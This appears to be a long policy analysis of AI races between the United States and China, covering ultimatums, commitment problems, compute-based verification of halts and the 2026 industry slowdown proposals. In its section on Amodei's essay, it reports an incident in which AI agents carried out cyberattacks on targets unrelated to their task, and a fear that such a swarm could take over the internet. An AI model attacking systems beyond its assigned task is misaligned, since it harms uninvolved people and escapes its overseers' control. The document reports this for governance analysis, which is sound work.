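A leader might instead threaten harm that leaves its rival's nuclear forces intact. Hendrycks and colleagues call this level of power "subnuclear dominance" and give the example of a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Such a threat is more believable than a disarming strike because it requires less advanced technology. Carrying it out would still be dangerous, since a rival whose power and water systems had collapsed might respond with nuclear weapons.

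Timing makes the proposal harder still. Aschenbrenner would make his offer once it was clear that the United States was going to win, which could be before it had the weapons that winning would bring. China's nuclear forces would still work then, but China would know they might soon stop working. The lead would therefore frighten China most while the United States could not yet protect itself. Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this problem and expects incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least initially.

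Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it hid how close it was, or if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning the race. An ultimatum would undermine the first two conditions, because a rival would learn from it that the technology matters enormously and would suspect that the leader is close to building it. A lead large enough to support the ultimatum would undermine the third. They also cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. That result fits their argument, though a game is weak evidence of what governments would do.

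### Whether a rival could believe the promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, their term for using powerful AI to destroy other states. They want to avert a preventive war while the United States keeps developing AI, and they do not propose that anyone else stop. But a government demanding a halt would have to make the same promise, and Patell and Guest identify two problems with it.

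The power shift problem is that the United States' present conduct, and the penalties it would face today for breaking its word, may give a rival little evidence of how it would act once it was far stronger. It might behave well now because it needs trading partners and fears retaliation, but AI could remove those constraints. A penalty that seems enormous today might also seem small to a country that AI had made many times richer.

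The type shift problem is that the leading country's aims may change. A new president may want different things, as Iran found in 2018 when the United States left the nuclear deal. Even if China believed everything an American president said about his intentions, it could still not know what his successor would do with superintelligence. The same officials may also become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

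Because of these problems, just spending money on reassurance would not work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 40 to a restrained United States and 100 to an aggressive one. The aggressive one values it more because it plans to dominate China later. If reassurance costs 30, both would pay, and China could not tell which one it faced. If it costs 50, only the aggressive one would pay. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion more formally: a cost that a state pays however it behaves later gives it no reason to behave well.

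A deposit that the United States loses only if it attacks would be better. In the example, any deposit worth more than 60 would remove the incentive to dominate. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States would keep many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips would serve as a modern form of hostage, which Schelling recommended when a promise has to last.

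The chips would have to be valuable enough to outweigh the gain from domination, but the power shift problem makes that value hard to set. If AI raised the gain from 60 to 600, the deposit would be too small. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

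Another option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. American models would then refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. The United States would give up much less than it would by handing over chips, and it would be restating a principle it has already endorsed in the UN Charter. But training doesn't reliably make models follow their specifications, and anyone with access to a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret model without the rule. The rule might help a little as a public signal, but it is far too weak a guarantee for a country deciding whether to give up its own AI program.

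Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are uncertain. A modest promise might be enough to prevent an attack if China doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy China. If China expects to catch up eventually, the promise would need to hold for only a few years.

An ultimatum would make these problems worse. By threatening China over frontier AI, the United States would show that it took the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously and was willing to use its lead for coercion. If China complied, it would also be unable to catch up, so the promise would have to last as long as the halt. Both the chance of exploitation and the loss from it would rise in the earlier inequality.

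### Warnings and mutual restraint

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of AI, thinks pressure can still be useful if it pushes a rival toward something that benefits both sides. *Coercive Cooperation*, published on AI Prospects, uses Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat commits a state to punish its rival even though doing so may hurt the state itself. A warning describes what the state would do anyway in its own interest. "If you attack us, we will defend ourselves" is a warning, and a state needs no special effort to make it believable.

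Drexler proposes that a state warn its rival that an unrestrained AI race could destroy them both. In his rough payoffs, each state gets 95 if both cooperate, while a state that dominates gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek to dominate, either could end up with 100 or −100. A state can still gain 5 by cheating a rival that cooperates, so cooperation depends on inspections and defenses good enough to make cheating fail. Drexler expects advanced AI to help provide both, which is possible but unproven.

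A warning would be of little use to a state demanding a one-sided halt. If the United States intends to keep building AI regardless of what China does, the danger from American AI remains after China stops, so that danger gives China no reason to stop. The warning becomes useful only if American restraint depends on Chinese restraint. Drexler accepts something like this, since he says the rival should be welcome to apply the same pressure in return. He wants both sides to redirect the competition toward defensive weapons and ways of verifying what the other is doing, and he doesn't ask either to stop developing AI.

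Mazarr would drop the threats. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States be open about its policy and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, watch Chinese progress closely, and make its society harder to damage.

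This plan rests on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to build new weapons. If so, no single lead would let one country dominate the other, and an ultimatum would be unnecessary. If progress is much more sudden, a promise not to attack could leave the losing state with little protection. Mazarr thinks the plan could survive some sudden advances, but he gives fewer reasons for this than for expecting gradual progress.

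Mazarr also disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about where to put data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want them in remote places, without heavy fortification, so that a rival could disable them without killing many people. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that an attack would fail. This would make a first strike less tempting but also make the computing power harder for a rival to count. A country that did this could find it harder to prove later that it had stopped frontier development.

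## What a halt would require and how a breach would be seen

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an AI halt as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has good reason to think progress can resume without catastrophe. A government that received this demand would still have to ask which projects to close, whether its companies could keep selling their existing models, and what evidence would get the penalty lifted.

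In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty that covers what a halt would require and how a breach would be detected. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty would bind both the United States and China, so it is not an ultimatum, but a state that wanted to impose a halt on a rival would need terms about as specific.

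### The terms of the draft agreement

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can start, the developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. Smaller runs need no permission. Post-training (further training of a finished model) has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which applies to every model that existed before the treaty.

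These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Other proposals would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose bans begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

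Inspectors can't check compliance with the limits unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Inspectors would watch these facilities through cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

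The 120-day deadline may be unrealistic. In the draft's own timetable, authorities find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but need two years to find the smallest. Willing partners could probably accept that delay, but under an ultimatum, A would have to decide on day 121 whether B was cheating or just slow.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each one needs the consent of an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish the same kind of veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no government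 has yet used the procedure.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or spread training across small sites that inspectors can't watch. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in the riskiest organizations.

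### The limits in chips and days

The time that an illegal run would take depends on the number of chips:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × 86,400)

The draft assumes that the chips work at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and that the run achieves half that speed, which is realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days (631,000 seconds) and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. The last column applies the same calculation to 10^26 FLOP, the limit in the example of states A and B.

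| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

The draft leaves sets of up to 16 chips unmonitored, partly because a secret run on so few chips would take two years, which is impractically long. But the same chips could reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in 73 days, so that limit would be much easier to break without being detected.

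Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centers with 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling plants. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. The estimate comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

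A thousand hidden chips could break a limit of 10^24 in 12 days but would need more than three years to break one of 10^26. A coercer that chose the looser limit could therefore rely much more on satellites, though it would have to accept more capable models. Enforcing the stricter limit depends on sales records, informers and the target's own police. The sales records are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

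### What a limit on training misses

A fixed limit on training computation would allow more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years, and by then 16 chips could train it in 81 days. The draft bans research as well as large training runs because of this decline.

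Models also improve after their main training. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that post-training and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, can extend a model's abilities in ways its developers don't foresee. The draft limits large post-training runs, but its training limits don't cover better prompts or scaffolding, which leave the model's parameters unchanged.

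AI that does research would undermine the limits further. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI development much just by being run. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Most secret projects now need both rare experts and chips. Once AI can do the research, they will need only chips, and far fewer to run a model than to train one. A target that kept its existing models could then use them to continue the research.

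A government may also not know what its own companies are doing. The draft makes each state answerable for every organization on its territory, but Scher and colleagues say Washington still needs to arrange better information-sharing between laboratories and officials. If a Chinese company secretly broke the limit, Beijing could promise compliance in good faith and still be in breach. Scher suggests using AI tools to read all of a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors would then have to make sure the laboratory had shown the tools all its code and that the tools were hard to fool.

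### Whether a rival can see progress

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives broader reasons to doubt that a state can reliably monitor a rival's AI progress. He was criticizing the sabotage threats that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but a demand for a halt depends on the same monitoring. Arnold argues that chips, data centers and compute are poor guides to how close a state is to superintelligence, because better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because it happens too fast or because there are too many laboratories to watch. And a state that spies on a rival's work can also steal it, which gives the rival a reason to hide even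 permitted work.

A false alarm or a missed breach could be disastrous. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concluding that it is racing ahead. Under an ultimatum, that mistake could lead A to punish a state that had complied. Arnold also imagines Washington missing a powerful new model design, which under an ultimatum would let a violation go unpunished.

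Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They say that in most projections, AI systems would take months or years to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that difficulty seeing what rivals are doing is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that threats can work without an exact threshold.

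Monitoring data centers is a good way to detect large training runs but not work on algorithms, which has no physical footprint. The argument for imprecise lines, which Delaney makes, works better for deterrence than for a demand to stop.

MIRI argues that a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach if it could detect the breach only through the inspections it is demanding. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers, because outsiders can watch these activities more easily. It accepts that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

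New tools could make declared sites easier to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. If inspectors later had questions, the owner would have to show that its declared work matched the record. This method would not find chips that a state had never declared. Monitoring devices built into the chips are further off, and Scher and colleagues think good ones would take two to five years to develop.

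### How nuclear inspection differs

The IAEA checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Fingerprinting would help check correctness. Completeness is much harder to check for AI, because inspectors would lack some of what nuclear inspectors have to work with.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes how the IAEA tracks nuclear material from production to use and takes environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. AI inspectors could count chips by serial number, and few factories make the advanced ones. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that anyone with access to a trained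 model can copy it. Even if a state surrendered all its chips, it could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

Nuclear inspectors can also seal what they have counted. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place worldwide, and its inspectors monitored North Korea's frozen plutonium plants for eight years. Inspectors could seal a data center just as well if its owner switched it off. But the draft lets data centers keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. One option is to slow the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

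The time needed to resume may be the largest difference. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. A state that expelled inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in three hours and 10^26 in twelve days. It would have broken the main limit before other governments could agree on a response, though it would not have superintelligence at that point. Scher and colleagues say that shutting down existing chips and the industry that makes them might extend the time to a decade or more, but they doubt that this is worth losing the present uses of AI. Their draft instead requires a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A government in a hurry would probably ignore both conditions.

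The IAEA settled its model agreement for nuclear inspections only thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The first Soviet-American arms limits relied on satellites and other intelligence because Moscow had objected to inspectors on its territory. For AI, satellites would cover only the largest sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baker's more hopeful argument that verification could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. That seems plausible for large training runs but much less so for research.

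### The easiest and hardest demands to verify

A ban on new training runs above a high limit, such as 10^26 FLOP, would be the easiest demand to verify, because a run of that size needs either a large data center or years of secret work. B could comply while still selling its existing models, training smaller ones and improving its methods, so its AI would keep getting better. After two years of improvement at the historical rate, a run just under the limit would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train at the start of that period.

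A ban on research would be the hardest to verify. Scher cites a study that examined the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft leaves twice that much computing power unmonitored.

Researchers would have some trouble making much progress in secret. Many ideas that work in small tests fail at larger scale, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Of the 28 verification methods Scher lists, whistleblowers and traditional intelligence-gathering look the most effective against secret projects, though a lack of reports from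 them wouldn't prove that there was no breach.

Under a research ban, B could still run its current models and develop narrow applications, but it would have to let foreign officials question its scientists and monitor its laboratories.

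## The 2026 slowdown proposals and who stops first

In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began to argue publicly for slowing down. They asked for much less than a halt, but their proposals raised the question of which side has to give something up first, a question that had divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946.

### What the companies proposed

The best-known proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with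 similar faults could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
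3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that other company leaders endorsed the essay within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind added their support by evening. Mok thinks their concern must be real at some level but notes that they also had large competitive, financial and political interests at stake.

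By "pacing", Amodei means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. By 7 December he was willing to support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He may think such a freeze is unlikely, which would reconcile the two statements.

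On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that they suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counted OpenAI among the companies that want to pace frontier development.

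None of this is an ultimatum. Amodei asks for China's cooperation without attaching a threat. But he also wants Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers abroad. These measures would apply whether or not China cooperated, so they are a form of denial rather than a threat.

Amodei needs both parts of the plan because he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, as Bauschard (2026) summarizes in *The Race to What?*. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety. Public estimates put Chinese models only three to eight months behind, so American companies can't slow down by a year unless their lead grows or China slows down too.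 Anthropic has argued that stricter chip controls could stretch the lead to 12 to 24 months, which would be about enough, but those controls also give Beijing less reason to slow down voluntarily.

### Replies from China and from other critics

Chinese critics focused on the chip controls. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a People's Daily reprint of a Global Times article, quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

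Others questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said he wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which compete with it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide national security, and that this raises its valuation. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

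The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering on 14 September but also said that all parties should work together on AI (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

It is less certain that the commerce ministry replied to the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. In the Associated Press account, the ministry was instead answering an American accusation that Chinese developers were distilling American models.

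The Chinese critics described the chip controls accurately, since Amodei said openly that he wanted to widen the lead. But they left out that his first two steps would slow American companies, including his own. A country can also restrict a rival's technology while negotiating with it, as the United States did with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In the same ABC News report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, more practically, what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington sought it while restricting China's compute. Amodei's answer in November was to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which withholds the concession China would probably value most.

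Some Western critics had the opposite worry, that Anthropic's plan would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump, who had just declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". But *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

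Amodei's plan would put China ahead only if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, which he rules out. But they could do so by mistake. If Washington believed they were eight months ahead when they were only three months ahead, and they slowed down by eight months, they would end up five months behind.

### What the two governments agreed

Neither government took up the idea of a slowdown. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that the United States was ahead of China. Five days later, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about.

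The summit for which Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September fitted that description. It produced the regular dialogue and the incident channel. The two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and to hold their next exchange by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

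The White House quickly limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A verified halt would need common rules and foreign inspectors, and it is hard to see how Washington could accept those without contradicting this position.

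Beijing has sounded more open to international rules. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wrote that China should move faster to build a system for managing AI security risks. But Beijing has not offered to slow AI development, and its support for rules does not imply that it wants to.

The two leaders did not resolve the chip dispute when they met in Shenzhen in November. But the dialogue had begun by the end of that month, so officials at least had a forum to discuss a slowdown if either government later wanted one.

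### How a pause changes the gap

An example with invented numbers shows what asymmetric sequencing, in which the target stops first or alone, does to a race. The leader is six months ahead of its rival, and both advance at the same pace whenever they are working. After any set of pauses:

new gap = old gap + months the rival stops − months the leader stops

Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability. The leader needs six more months of work to reach that level, and the rival needs twelve.

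| Who stops | Gap after 12 months | Who reaches the dangerous level first, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader, after 6 months |
| Only the rival, for 12 months | Leader 18 months ahead | Leader, after 6 months |
| Both, for 12 months | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader, after 18 months |
| Only the leader, for 12 months | Rival 6 months ahead | Rival, after 12 months |
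| Each in turn for 3 months, leader first | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader, after 12 months |

When the leader and its rival take turns pausing, the gap falls to three months during the leader's pause and returns to six during the rival's. Each works for half of the year, so the effect over the year is the same as if both had worked at half speed.

If only the rival halts, the gap triples, but the first dangerous system is not delayed, because the leader was going to build it anyway. Such a halt makes sense for a leader that fears what its rival would do with advanced AI. It helps much less if the leader fears that someone will lose control of AI, because the leader would face that danger first.

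The example probably overstates how far a paused rival would fall behind. Following is usually easier than leading, so a state that resumed work could copy published methods or distill the leader's newer models and catch up faster than it fell behind. It could do neither if the leader kept its best work secret.

A month's lead also matters more when progress is fast. The next table, again with invented rates, shows how many times better the leader's systems would be on a measure of ability that doubles at a steady rate.

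| Time for ability to double | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 18-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |

A rival that is somewhat behind and stops for a year ends up clearly behind at the slowest of these rates, and may be too far behind to compete at the fastest.

The gap could grow even faster if the leader's AI systems speed up its own research, which Amodei says has started across the industry. If the leader's pace doubles halfway through the rival's one-year pause, the leader makes progress that year that would have taken 18 months at the old pace, and the gap grows to 24 months.

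The figures in the table are a poor guide to military power, because a model that is many times better on one measure doesn't make its owner many times stronger. Bauschard points out that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, and that a country can lead in frontier models while its rival leads in robotics or manufacturing. But a government deciding whether to stop can't be sure how poor a guide the figures are, so it would have to allow for the possibility that a large lead in AI brings a large lead in everything else.

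### The leader's case and the rival's

The state that leads in AI can make a respectable argument for asking its rival to stop first. If the leader stops and the rival cheats, the rival takes the lead, whereas a rival that stops while the leader cheats only falls further behind. A leader that thinks losing its lead would be disastrous has good reason not to risk it. Amodei thinks it would be, because a China in the lead could dominate democracies militarily. Anthropic adds that whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that democracies should be the ones to shape them.

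The leader can also appeal to safety. With a six-month lead, it can't pause for long without falling behind, but with an 18-month lead, it could pause for a year and still be six months ahead. So it might tell its rival that if the rival halts now, the leader can slow down later, when its systems are more dangerous. If the leader is also the more careful of the two, everyone is safer if it develops those systems first.

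Beijing could fairly cite Amodei's own essay to question the claim that American companies are more careful. He wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". (Alignment means making AI systems do what their developers intend.) But he also described OpenAI's agents attacking systems they had not been asked to attack, and said that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

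The rival's best reply is again the commitment problem, since it would have to make its concession immediately for a benefit the leader might never deliver. Once the leader is 18 months ahead, it will have more to gain from using its lead than from giving up a year of it, and its next government may not feel bound by the promise. An American promise of later restraint would be especially hard to believe from a president who says that whoever wins AI wins.

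The rival could add that halting would not make the leader's systems safer, and that it could not recover the lost time if the deal collapsed.

Asking for a large one-sided sacrifice could also endanger the country in the lead. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look like "a closing window" to China. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. A demand that would triple that lead is likely to make such action more tempting.

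The rival has the stronger argument if the main danger is losing control of AI, because its halt alone would barely reduce that danger. If the main danger is what the rival would do with AI, the leader's position is reasonable, but it is also the one the rival is least likely to accept, because it is based on the rival being the threat. A leader that insisted on the rival stopping first would have to make a severe threat or offer a great deal in return.

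### Ways to avoid going first

The simplest remedy is for both sides to stop on the same day. Inspectors would have to be in place beforehand, because a training run at a large data center could exceed a limit within days. Neither side would have to trust the other for long, and the gap between them would stay at six months.

If a halt freezes a six-month gap, the rival stays in second place for as long as the halt lasts. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that keeps it there permanently. He wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

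Salib's proposal, unlike Amodei's, is compellence. It asks less of China than a demand for a one-sided halt would, because the United States would restrain itself in return, and this should make it easier for China to yield. China could still retaliate with export controls on rare earths and other minerals, as it has after earlier American restrictions. The threat would also confirm the suspicion that talk of safety is a cover for pressure, so the United States would have to make its own compliance unusually easy to verify.

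Another way to avoid keeping the rival in second place is to agree on a limit to ability instead of a stopping date. If the limit is the leader's present level, the leader stops at once, the rival works for six more months to reach it, and both then wait. Altman and Brockman's limits would work roughly like this if Chinese laboratories accepted them. A shared limit should appeal to China, and Washington would dislike it, because the United States would give up its lead. Perplexity would also be a difficult measure for rivals to use, since inspectors can measure it only on models that a developer shows them.

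A shared speed limit is easier for the leader to accept. Amodei included one in the principles for American legislation that he published in November, to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the building of their successors. If a similar rule bound both countries equally, the leader would stay the same number of months ahead, but each month would give it a smaller advantage in ability. In the second table, slowing the doubling time from 3 months to 12 shrinks a six-month lead from 4 times the rival's ability to 1.4 times. The rival would still be behind but would have less to fear from it. Of the possible bargains, this one seems to require the least of both sides, though inspectors would find a rate of progress harder to check than the size of a training run.

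Governments that distrust each other too much for any of these could start with small reciprocal steps. If they take turns pausing for one month instead of three, the side that goes first risks losing only one month. The leader can take that risk more easily, because a state six months ahead would still be five months ahead after a one-month pause. If the lead is only three months, as one estimate of the American lead suggests, the leader has less room to pause and would want an even smaller first step.

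The early steps need not be pauses. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. Beijing would be unlikely to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, but each government could let a few of the other's inspectors into one data center before either stopped anything. Reports through the incident channel would be an even smaller first step. The two sides would have to agree on which steps count as equivalent, which the "action for action" formula left open in the talks with North Korea.

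Small steps work only if diplomacy can keep up with the technology. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that AI is advancing faster than most institutions, including governments, can manage. If ability doubles every twelve months, a side that pauses for one month loses about 6% of its ability relative to the other. If it doubles every three months, the loss is about 21%, so the steps have to get shorter as progress speeds up. In September, Washington and Beijing set a November deadline only for their next exchange of views. Monthly pauses would require them to inspect, report and respond several times as fast.
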